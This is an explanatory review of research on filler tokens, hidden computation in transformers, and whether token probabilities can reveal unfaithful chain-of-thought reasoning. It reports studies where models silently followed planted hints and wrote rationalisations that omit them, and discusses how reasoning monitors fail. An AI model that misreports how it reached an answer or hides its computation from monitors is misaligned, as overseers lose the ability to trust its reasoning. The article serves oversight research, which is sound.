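# Filler Tokens, Hidden Computation and the Limits of Token-Level Signals of Faithful Reasoning

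## How a model computes between question and answer, and what can be observed

A large language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. It answers many questions better if it first writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought. For some questions, a row of meaningless dots in place of the reasoning also helps some recent models. Tokens like these, which come between the question and the answer but carry no information about the question, are called filler tokens.

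A model might get the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" wrong when it has to answer at once, but right when a row of dots comes first. The correct answer is 80, because tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6. This example is only an illustration, because the effect shows up in averages. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3, a large model whose weights anyone can download, on 1,500 questions of this form. Accuracy rose from 21.1% with no filler to 24.1% with 50 dots, and this gain over answering at once is called the uplift. When the filler was counting ("1 2 3") instead of dots, 135 answers changed from wrong to right, but enough others changed from right to wrong to keep the net gain small.

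In these experiments the researchers type the dots themselves. They instruct the model to give a number and no explanation, tell it that filler will appear, and show it five solved examples in the same format. The question, the dots and the word "Answer:" follow. The dots are the same for every question, so a reader can't learn anything from them about tungsten or how the model got to 80. Whatever work made the difference was hidden computation, meaning computation that affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the visible tokens.

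### From tokens to the next token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens. It converts each token in the text into a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, and passes the vector through about 60 layers, each of which changes it. A model's activations are the vectors at every layer and every token position.

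A layer does two things, as Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, explain. It mixes information across positions, an operation called attention, and then it transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is the only operation through which one position can affect another. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, the key describes what the position has to offer, and the value is the content itself. The layer compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $i$ up to $t$, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

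$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(s_{ti})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(s_{tj})}, \qquad s_{ti} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The model averages the values $v_i$ using these weights, then applies a linear map to get the result at position $t$.

The sum stops at $t$, so a position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. Filler placed before the question should therefore be useless, because it cannot use information from the question. Brauer and colleagues found no uplift from filler placed there.

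The keys and values of earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. At the last position, the model converts the vector from the top layer into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The software samples one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again for the new position. A prompt needs no sampling, so the model processes all of its positions in a single pass, including any dots it contains.

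Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. If the model gives "80" a probability of 0.99, the entropy is near zero. If ten numbers share the probability equally, the entropy is about 3.3 bits.

### The token route and the activation route

An earlier position can affect the answer in two ways. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025), a paper about reworking the cache, has a notation that shows both at once:

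$$(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad p(x_{t+1}) = \text{softmax}(\text{head}(o_t))$$

At each step, the model takes the newest token $x_t$ and the cache $h_{t-1}$ from all earlier positions as input. It computes its logits from the top-layer vector $o_t$.

The token route carries information through the token $x_t$. When a model writes "tungsten is 74", the 74 becomes input to the first layer at the next step. Each token is chosen from 129,000 options, so it carries at most 17 bits, but anyone can read it. The route also leads from the last layer back to the first, so a result that took 60 layers to compute can be the starting point for 60 more.

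The activation route, through $h_{t-1}$, can carry far more information than a sampled token. One position in DeepSeek V3 has about 430,000 numbers in its activations, and later positions can access keys and values computed from them. But what layer 20 produces at a dot's position can reach later positions only from layer 21 upward. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes such paths as going only "up" through the layers or "right" to later tokens. Information can get from a high layer back to a low one only by passing through a sampled token.

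Written reasoning passes information through both tokens and activations, while filler uses only activations. Because the researchers fixed the dots in advance, the software discards the model's predictions at those positions, and the dots themselves contain no information about tungsten. But the activations computed at the dots can take in information from the question through attention, and the model can use those activations when it computes the answer.

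Brauer and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek V3 relies on this. They used pairs of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The two questions in each pair added the same number but required recalling different facts. They then copied only the cache entries at the dots from one run into the other, leaving the visible text unchanged. With 100 dots, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. The activations at the dots therefore carried content specific to the question. Most answers did not change, which is unsurprising because the answer position could still attend directly to the original question.

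Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that tokens are the only thing that persists from one step to the next. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard before each loss. They don't count the key-value cache as an exception, because it holds nothing that the model would not rebuild exactly from the same tokens. They are right about this, and it is compatible with computation over filler tokens. If the cache were deleted after 50 dots, a fresh pass over the question and the dots would produce the same activations, with whatever intermediate results they contain. So the model has no secret store of facts, but it does work that the text doesn't show. Anyone with the model's weights and the full text can in principle repeat that work and inspect it.

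It is less clear how much models prepare for later positions in ordinary text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, compared two explanations for why what a model computes at one position helps at later ones. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something that is useful only at later positions. Under "breadcrumbs", what helps at the current position happens to help later too. They found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. A later paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), tested predictions up to five tokens ahead in Google's Gemma 2 and found that pre-cached features contributed less to them than features with a direct use at the current position. Much of the apparent planning in ordinary prose may therefore be a by-product of predicting the next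 token. It is hard to explain computation over a row of dots this way. Predicting another dot requires no chemistry, so if the activations at a dot encode the number 74, it is almost certainly there for use at a later position.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness and monitorability are two properties of written reasoning that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how closely the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a human or machine reader can learn what they need to know from the text, such as whether the model is cheating on a task.

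*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms more strictly. A reasoning step is faithful if the activations encode its content and this encoding helps to cause the output. Monitorability, unlike faithfulness, depends on the monitor. A behaviour is monitorable for a given kind of monitor if that monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on cases it has not seen.

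Their evidence that the two can separate comes from two case studies. In one, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. Removing a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This borderline result suggests some link between the stated step and the computation. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It agreed with the human label 42% of the time, less than the 53% that always answering "correct" would have scored, so the weak point in this study was the jury's reading. In the other study, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint from a supposed authority had changed, but seven analyses of the activations found no compact mechanism behind the change.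 This study is the weaker evidence because a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor.

Faithfulness and monitorability are measured differently. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores faithfulness by how much the chain of thought helps a predictor anticipate the model's answer to an altered version of the question. To measure monitorability, the experimenters introduce something that changes the model's answer and test whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can detect the influence. Both tests measure behaviour rather than the computation itself, so a good faithfulness score is only indirect evidence that the chain of thought reflects that computation.

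A text can be useful to a monitor without being a full account of the computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, in defence of reading models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They argue that if a model writes down a plan to cheat, a monitor can detect it even if the text leaves out other parts of the computation. Filler dots reflect none of the computation and give a monitor no information, although it can still look up tungsten and carbon and check the sum.

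### What an observer may have

Some methods use token-level signals, a middle ground between reading a model's text and examining its internals. A token-level signal is any measure computed from the model's output probabilities at points along the visible text. Token entropy is one example. Other signals rely on the forced answer, which is the answer a model gives when someone cuts off its reasoning at a chosen point and makes it answer. Which of these methods an observer can use depends on their access to the model.

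| What the observer has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The text alone | Reading the reasoning, or having another model judge it |
| The probability of each token in the text | Seeing where the model was sure of what it wrote and where it was not |
| The full logits | Exact token entropy, and the probability of any possible next token at any point |
| The ability to cut off and re-run the model | Forced answers, deletion or rewording of steps, insertion of filler |
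| The activations | Direct search for intermediate results, and transplants between runs |

The levels of access in these rows overlap. Someone who can re-run a model but sees only text can still estimate the probability of a forced answer by asking for it many times, while an observer with logits can read it from one run. Measuring uplift requires even less access. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) measured it in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, by counting right answers with and without filler. Only the access in the last row lets an observer see the activations at the dots directly. With the other rows, an observer can at most see their effect on the model's output probabilities.

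Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, meaning a model's outputs and sometimes its chain of thought. They distinguish this from grey-box access, which includes some internals, such as log-probabilities or certain activations, and white-box access, which includes everything. Companies have commercial reasons to be cautious about giving more access, since outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

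For closed models, the fuller token-level signals are mainly of use to the developers and anyone they let in. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide now archived, describes an interface that returns the log-probability of each output token and at most five likely alternatives. That is enough to approximate entropy when the model is nearly certain, but not when the probability is spread over dozens of tokens. Anthropic shows users of Claude at most a summary of the chain of thought, and even a full set of probabilities for the summary could not replace those for the original. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reject requests in which the user has written the beginning of the model's reply, which rules out the most direct way for a user to force an answer. Models with open weights, such as DeepSeek V3, allow every kind of access in the table.

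### The question and three positions on it

If a model can work out its answer in its activations while the visible text contributes nothing, can anyone tell from token probabilities whether its written reasoning is faithful?

One position is that token probabilities carry evidence of faithful reasoning, because a reasoning step that matters to the answer should change the answer's probability and a decorative one should not. A second comes from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), which trained small transformers to solve problems using dots as filler tokens. It holds that the visible tokens can be detached from the computation, since a model may use their positions for work unrelated to their content. Korbak and colleagues, and more formally Brown-Cohen and colleagues, argue that the architecture limits hidden computation, because activations pass only from lower layers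 to higher ones and any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must at some point pass through the text.

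## The case for token probabilities as evidence about faithfulness

The case for token-level signals starts from a weakness of the main alternative, reading the reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) shows this weakness with an algebra problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The model answered E, but when the researchers added a remark suggesting B, it wrote a sound-looking derivation of B and never mentioned the remark. A judge who sees only the prose cannot tell this derivation from real work.

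Someone who can re-run the model can also measure how likely B was before the first step, whether each step made it likelier, and whether the model still gives B when a step is removed. These measurements concern the model's behaviour, which its prose may misreport. They also don't require a trained probe. A probe is a small classifier that picks out some property from a model's activations. Training one to detect unfaithfulness requires access to the activations and many labelled traces, and such labels are scarce.

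Some of the signals take almost no extra compute. Every run of a model already produces the logits needed to calculate token entropy, as noted in *ERR+* (2026), a training method that rewards falling entropy. Forced answers can take nearly as little. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gave a forecasting model an empty reasoning block and read its answer probabilities from a single pass, using a fiftieth to a seventieth of the compute needed to let it reason. On 67% of test questions, the forced answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning. Nobody could have learned from the reasoning alone that the model would give the same answer without it.

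### Six signals and what each assumes

Let $q$ be the question, $c_1$ to $c_T$ the reasoning steps and $a$ the final answer. The examples below reuse the question about the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and their probabilities are invented. The model writes three steps, "Tungsten is element 74", "Carbon is element 6" and "74 + 6 = 80", and answers 80.

Token entropy at position $t$ is

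$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log_2 p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$. If the model has written "Tungsten is element" and gives "74" a probability of 0.9 and "73" a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The assumption is that high entropy marks an open choice and that a lasting fall marks commitment to one line of reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses token entropy in this way to save effort. Its method traces the circuits inside a model, which is too expensive to do for every token, so it first drops the tokens with extremely low entropy.

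The answer-probability trajectory follows the final answer under forced answering:

$$P_i = P(a \mid q, c_1, \ldots, c_i), \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, T$$

Suppose the probability of the answer, 80, is 0.20 before any reasoning, then 0.35, 0.90 and 0.98 after the three steps. This rise suggests that the model used the written reasoning to reach its answer. A probability of 0.98 at the start would suggest that the model had its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

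Researchers summarize the trajectory in different ways. Answer tracing uses the change at each step, which in the example is 0.15, 0.55 and 0.08. Early answering, as *CASE* (2026) describes it, cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and computes the area over the curve of the probability that the model keeps its answer. A large area means that the model needed most of the text to settle on that answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) instead looks for the commitment point, the first step at which the forced answer is correct, and counts every later step as performance. If 80 becomes the top answer after the second step in the example, then "74 + 6 = 80" counts as performance, although few readers would object to a model writing out its sum. The paper calls what it measures temporal faithfulness and distinguishes it from logical faithfulness (whether the premises entail the answer) and causal faithfulness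 (whether the visible steps caused the computation).

Step removal deletes one step at a time and averages the effect on the answer:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|\,P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps but } c_i)\,\bigr|$$

A high score should mean that the answer depends on the stated steps, and therefore that the reasoning is faithful. In the example, deleting the sum lowers the probability of the answer to 0.90. Deleting either fact might lower it only to 0.97, because the sum repeats both numbers. The score is then (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.08) / 3, or about 0.03. The chain may still be faithful, and its score is very low only because it repeats itself.

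Prefix instability measures how much the whole distribution over possible answers moves from one step to the next:

$$PI = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert p_t - p_{t-1}\rVert_1$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution over answers after the first $t$ steps, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With only two outcomes, "80" and "anything else", the second step in the example moves the distribution by 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 and the third by 0.16, so the instability is 0.63. As with step removal, the rationale is that reasoning that changes the answer probabilities is contributing to the answer. The sum starts at the second step, so it omits any change the first step made.

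Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, also test a signal called information gain, which compares the probabilities of the reasoning tokens with and without the question in view. Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the reasoning:

$$IG = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, q)\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, q)$$

If the question raises the probability of "74" from 0.5 to 0.9, that token contributes about 0.36 bits. The signal is based on the assumption that a question has shaped the reasoning if it makes the reasoning more predictable. One problem with using it to test faithfulness is that the formula doesn't include the final answer, so the signal can't show whether the reasoning led to that answer. Another is that $-p \log p$ is small for very unlikely tokens as well as for very likely ones. If the question makes a token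 fifty times more likely, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the formula gives a loss of 0.43 bits.

The entropy of sampled answers needs no logits at all. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, cuts the reasoning off after each step, lets the model finish five times, and computes

$$H_k = -\sum_{a'} \hat p_k(a')\ln \hat p_k(a')$$

where $\hat p_k(a')$ is the share of completions after step $k$ that end in answer $a'$. If three of the five completions give 80, one gives 78 and one gives 82, the entropy is 0.95 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Four against one gives 0.50, and full agreement gives 0. Zhao calls a chain monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next, and assumes that a chain that never becomes less certain of its answer is unlikely to contain an error midway. The signal tracks whether the model has settled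 on some answer, which need not be the right one.

### How the signals fare against human labels

Testing any of these signals requires traces that people have already judged for faithfulness. Shen and colleagues collected more than 1,000 traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 378 questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, discussed disagreements and uncertain cases, then cross-checked each other's labels and discarded cases they could not resolve. They found more than 300 unfaithful traces. In about 42% of these, the reasoning seemed to justify an answer already chosen, and in most of the rest, the steps failed to connect with each other or with the answer.

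The experts' final agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa between 81 and 97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. But they had already discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so this measures the consensus they reached more than how well they would agree independently.

The benchmark compares eleven detectors. Two are baselines, a random guess and a measure of fluency. Five alter the reasoning or the question and check whether the answer changes, for example by adding mistakes or shuffling the answer options. Two, answer tracing and information gain, use logits. The last two are prompted language models, one judging each step and one judging the whole trace. The logit-based detectors ran only on Llama and Qwen, because the other two models are closed. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with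 the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flags.

| Detector (F1, Llama / Qwen) | Logic | Misconceptions | Algebra | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.4 / 37.0 | 42.7 / 34.8 | 37.4 / 40.7 | 43.8 / 46.8 |
| Answer tracing | 45.9 / 37.2 | 50.5 / 45.5 | 30.8 / 36.4 | 76.2 / 51.2 |
| Information gain | 51.2 / 42.0 | 40.5 / 57.8 | 20.2 / 39.3 | 9.5 / 41.2 |
| Judge of the whole trace | 77.7 / 64.6 | 69.7 / 76.1 | 67.8 / 73.3 | 79.2 / 69.2 |

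Answer tracing beats the random guess in six of the eight cells and beats information gain in three. Even its F1 of 76.2 on biomedicine is misleading, because most of Llama's traces there were unfaithful and a detector could get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. Its kappa with the experts was only 5.4 in that cell and was negative in the other seven. It is hard to tell whether the negative values mean that the signal points the wrong way, because the random guess also has a negative kappa in all eight cells, which chance alone would rarely produce.

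The judge's lead is large, but the comparison favours judges. The experts labelled the traces without seeing the computation. They looked for signs in the text, most often skipped steps and one-sided explanations, and a judge with a similar rubric looks for the same signs. A trace like the derivation of B, with no visible flaws, could easily be labelled "faithful", and a signal that flagged it as unfaithful would then be marked wrong. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether their signs match what happens inside the models.

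### Why step removal pointed the wrong way

Angdembay and colleagues audited the benchmark in July 2026, using the labels and step-removal scores from its public release. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one, where 0.5 is guessing. Step removal scored 0.349, which means it ranks such pairs the wrong way round about two times in three.

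They also tried a detector that calls a trace unfaithful if its answer is wrong. Nobody could deploy it, because it needs the answer key. It scored 0.696, at least as well as any of the metrics, because 69% of the unfaithful traces in the release had wrong answers. That share depends on the release, and was about 52% in an earlier version of the benchmark. Only a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, did better, at 0.782.

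A signal that only detects wrong answers could therefore look like a faithfulness detector. To remove this effect, Angdembay and colleagues split the traces by whether the answer was right.

| Signal (AUROC) | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Prefix instability, as intended | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Support for each step from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
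| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Prompted judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

No metric did detectably better than chance when the answers were wrong. The intervals are wide (step removal could be as high as 0.598, even with its sign reversed), so a modest effect may exist. The judge also did worse on wrong answers but stayed clearly above chance. Step removal and prefix instability were most informative when the answers were right, but in the opposite direction to what their rationale predicts.

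Angdembay and colleagues attribute the inversion to how models respond when a step is deleted. A model that can solve the problem works the answer out again, so its answer hardly shifts. If the trace rationalises an answer the model could not otherwise reach, the model cannot recover in this way, and its answer shifts a lot. The average scores on right answers fit this explanation, with step removal scores of 0.230 for faithful traces and 0.405 for post-hoc ones.

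Angdembay and colleagues found the same pattern in traces they built themselves. They took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. Step removal scored 0.389 on Llama and 0.251 on Qwen at separating these cases from genuine solutions. This support is weaker than it looks, as they acknowledge, because the genuine solutions came from problems the model could already solve without help, where deleting a step should matter least.

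The account also allows that step removal is right to give the sentence about carbon a low score, since a model that can reach 80 without the sentence does not need it. But it does not follow that the sentence is unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) helps to separate need from faithfulness by setting three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. It should be sufficient, so that a reader could work out the answer from it. It should be complete, so that the question holds no further information about the answer that the reasoning leaves out. And it should be necessary, so that changing it changes the answer. The derivation of B may well be sufficient and necessary, but it is not complete, because it leaves out the hint.

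Jia and colleagues measured sufficiency by the entropy of the answer when a separate model reads the chain of thought, and necessity by the shift in the answer's distribution when the chain is removed. They compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four other language models acting as judges, Qwen3 8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Answer entropy ranked the two models correctly, but the removal measure reversed them, a second inversion in a separate experiment with different labels. With only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time, so entropy's success here is weak evidence.

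A third kind of test avoids human labels. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) altered the facts a model relied on so that two versions of it gave the same answer for different reasons. One version might deny that Paris is the capital of France because it has Berlin as the capital, and the other because it has London. An explanation that cites Berlin is then faithful only to the first version, and a good metric should score it higher for that version. All seven metrics they tested, including early answering, often failed to beat chance. Metrics that used the change in probability did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. *CASE* later adopted early answering as one of its main metrics, citing a study by Zaman and Srivastava as showing that it is among the most reliable, but this is modest support given how often all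 the metrics failed to beat chance.

### Predicting a wrong answer

Much of the enthusiasm for entropy comes from a different task, predicting whether an answer is right. *ERR+* reports that on mathematics problems, token entropy in correct traces falls after an early phase of exploration and stays low, while in incorrect traces it remains high. This can help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful, because a model can reason faithfully to a wrong answer or rationalise a right one. In the benchmark paper, 185 of 790 traces with right answers were unfaithful, and 189 of 393 with wrong answers were faithful.

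Zhao's March 2026 study also addresses this task. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 63.0% of 300 grade-school mathematics problems correctly. In 221 of its chains (73.7%), answer entropy never rose, and 68.8% of those chains reached the right answer. A system that answered only those problems would therefore be 5.8 percentage points more accurate. Selecting the same number of chains by lowest final entropy raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while selecting them by total fall in entropy lowered it by 0.6. Zhao concluded that the shape of the entropy trajectory matters and the size of the fall does not.

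Still, 69 of the 221 monotone chains ended in a wrong answer. Zhao also tried a simple alternative, which was to sample three complete chains per problem, take the majority answer, and keep the 73.7% of problems with the strongest agreement. The majority answer was correct on 70.6% of these problems, and this method used about 830 tokens per problem, against about 1,500 for the entropy method. However, the entropy method can locate the step where the model became less certain.

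In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) repeated the study in September 2026 with four models on two complete test sets, one of 1,319 grade-school problems and one of 500 harder problems. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs. The finding about shape replicated. On the model Zhao had used, monotone chains were more accurate by 9.6 points on the easier set and 27.5 on the harder one, and they were also more accurate on both sets for the two other standard models. The number of times entropy rose predicted errors in all eight combinations of model and test set.

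The claim that the size of the fall doesn't matter held in only two of the eight combinations of model and problem type, one of which was the combination Zhao had originally measured. For the same model on the harder problems, the rank correlation between the total fall and correctness was 0.41. Cochran also found that the entropy at the final step alone separated right from wrong answers better than the monotone test in all eight combinations, measured by AUROC. Some of that advantage arises because he used the same five final samples to choose the model's answer, by majority, and to compute the final entropy. When he scored one set of chains by their own written answers instead, the AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, still above the monotone test at 0.541 and the count of rises at 0.660. The model's final certainty seems to predict correctness better than how smoothly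 it reaches that certainty.

The monotone test also failed on the kind of model now used for most hard reasoning. Cochran's fourth model, a small DeepSeek model distilled from a larger reasoning model, writes long, free-form chains. Only 17 of its 1,319 chains on the easier set and 3 of 500 on the harder set were monotone. More steps give entropy more chances to rise, and Cochran's token limit cut many of this model's chains short. The number of rises still predicted errors, so the graded version of the signal remained useful for this model.

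### Uncertainty and unfaithfulness without correctness

The most direct evidence that entropy has something to do with faithfulness itself comes from Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They had a language model draw a graph of each chain of thought, showing which earlier steps each step logically needs. They then used the reasoning model's own probabilities to measure how much each step, and the final answer, depended on earlier steps inside and outside that support. The unfaithfulness of the answer is

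$$U_Y = \frac{D_{1,Y}}{D_{1,Y} + D_{2,Y}}$$

where $D_{1,Y}$ is the answer's dependence on steps outside its logical support and $D_{2,Y}$ its dependence on the steps that do support it. In the tungsten example, an answer that leaned on an earlier aside about light bulbs would raise $D_{1,Y}$.

To check the measure, Liu and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model its own earlier answer and a claim that an expert had approved it, and told the model not to mention either. The answer's measured unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. The figure for the whole chain did not rise, but it did when they secretly supplied an outline of the reasoning instead.

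Across their models and datasets, the unfaithfulness of the answer correlated with the entropy of its tokens, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Neither the answer's unfaithfulness score nor the whole chain's was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. This supports the case for entropy, because it means entropy isn't just detecting wrong answers. But the relationship holds only near the end of the chain. For the Qwen3 model, answer entropy correlated only weakly with the unfaithfulness of the whole chain (0.04 to 0.15). The correlation between a step's entropy and its unfaithfulness weakened, and sometimes reversed, for steps further from the answer.

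Part of the correlation may also be arithmetic. If the supporting steps already make the answer almost certain, little uncertainty remains and the other steps can change little, so entropy and $D_{1,Y}$ both tend towards zero. Jia and colleagues found a related problem in a model they had trained to repair code. Once its answers were nearly certain, their measure of how much the answer bypassed the reasoning depended heavily on the answer's entropy. Another limit is that Liu and colleagues measured dependence between written steps, so an answer that came straight from the question, without help from any step, would hardly register.

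### What defenders can still claim

The record doesn't support using any of these signals as a general detector of unfaithful reasoning. It does support some narrower claims.

The safest inference from token probabilities is that a model did not need its written steps to reach an answer. We can infer this if, for example, the model gives 80 a probability of 0.98 when forced to answer before writing anything. The audit does not undermine this inference, which depends on the forced answer and not on what the experts thought of the prose. The inference is also useful in practice, because someone who learns that a model had settled on a medical or legal conclusion before writing a long argument for it has reason to check that conclusion some other way. However, the written steps are not always misleading, since they may be true and may be the same ones the model would use if it had to start again.

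Step removal also keeps some value if its direction is reversed, so that an answer that survives deletions counts as evidence of faithful reasoning. This means giving up the signal's original rationale. But among correct answers, where checking the answer can't help, the reversed signal separates post-hoc from faithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.667. Angdembay and colleagues found that controlling for the length of the chain barely changes this result. However, they chose the reversed direction after seeing the data, and the effect nearly vanished on the biomedical questions.

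Defenders can also fairly object that a benchmark built from readers' judgements might penalize a signal for being right. If the signal detected a mismatch between text and computation that no reader noticed, the benchmark would mark it as an error. Zaman and Srivastava partly answer this objection. They altered models to make certain explanations wrong, so they knew which ones were wrong without relying on readers, and the metrics still did poorly. However, they tested short explanations of simple facts and counts, not the long chains of reasoning that current models write.

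The hardest claim to defend is that a rising probability shows the text helped produce the answer, though this claim is what makes the trajectory appealing. A forced answer after the second step draws on two sentences and on every activation the model computed while processing them. When the probability of 80 rises from 0.35 to 0.90, the trajectory shows that the answer became available at that point, but it doesn't separate what the words contributed from what the model computed at their positions. In the models Pfau and colleagues trained, the words contributed nothing.

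## The case that visible tokens can be detached from the computation

Pfau and colleagues start from the fact that every token between a question and its answer, whatever it is, gives a transformer one more position at which to compute. If extra positions alone can raise accuracy, a chain of thought might help a model for that reason, whatever its content. Higher accuracy with the reasoning than without it would then not be evidence that the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

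They treat filler as the limit case of unfaithful reasoning. Tokens that serve only as room to compute are uninformative if they are dots, and can mislead if they spell out an argument unrelated to the computation. The problem would also affect most methods for aligning language models, such as training on human ratings or having testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods rely on judging a model by its output, and nobody can judge work done over dots that way.

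All of this concerns what transformers could do. When Pfau and colleagues published their paper in April 2024, most of the evidence suggested that large models did not actually do it.

### The null results of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether extra tokens alone could explain the benefit of a chain of thought. They replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with ellipses, varying the length in five-token steps from zero to the longest of 100 chains of thought sampled for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests. It fell slightly on some, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such sequences in training. They concluded that models do not use extra computation alone to do helpful unstated reasoning.

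However, filler had little chance to help on seven of the eight tests, because even real reasoning added less than five percentage points on them. On one of the seven, reasoning lowered accuracy. On the eighth test, a set of algebra word problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

Kshitij Sachan ran similar experiments in the same year. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. GPT-4 scored about ten points higher with filler on grade-school word problems but showed no clear gain on three other kinds of mathematics problem.

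These results did not show why filler had failed. The architecture might prevent models from using it, training might not have taught them to, or the tests might have been the wrong ones. The results also covered only ellipses and other simple filler, so a model that could not use an ellipsis might still have done unrelated computation at the positions of ordinary words. Many later models do gain from filler without any special training, as Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found when they tested 13 recent models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*.

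### Training models to pause

If models ignored dots because they had not been trained to use them, training might fix that. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a new "pause" token to the vocabulary and trained models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters to use it. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict general text, they inserted pauses at random until these made up a tenth of each sequence, but they did not train the models to predict the pauses. In finetuning, when a model is trained further on a particular task, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer, and they did the same at test time.

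To find out which stage mattered, they trained the models with pauses in both stages, in one or in neither. The table compares the larger model's results on nine tasks with those of the same model trained and tested without pauses.

| Pauses in pretraining | Pauses in finetuning and at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Mild gains on about five tasks, no gain or a loss on the rest |
| Yes | No | Clear gains on two tasks |
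| Yes | Yes | Gains on eight tasks |

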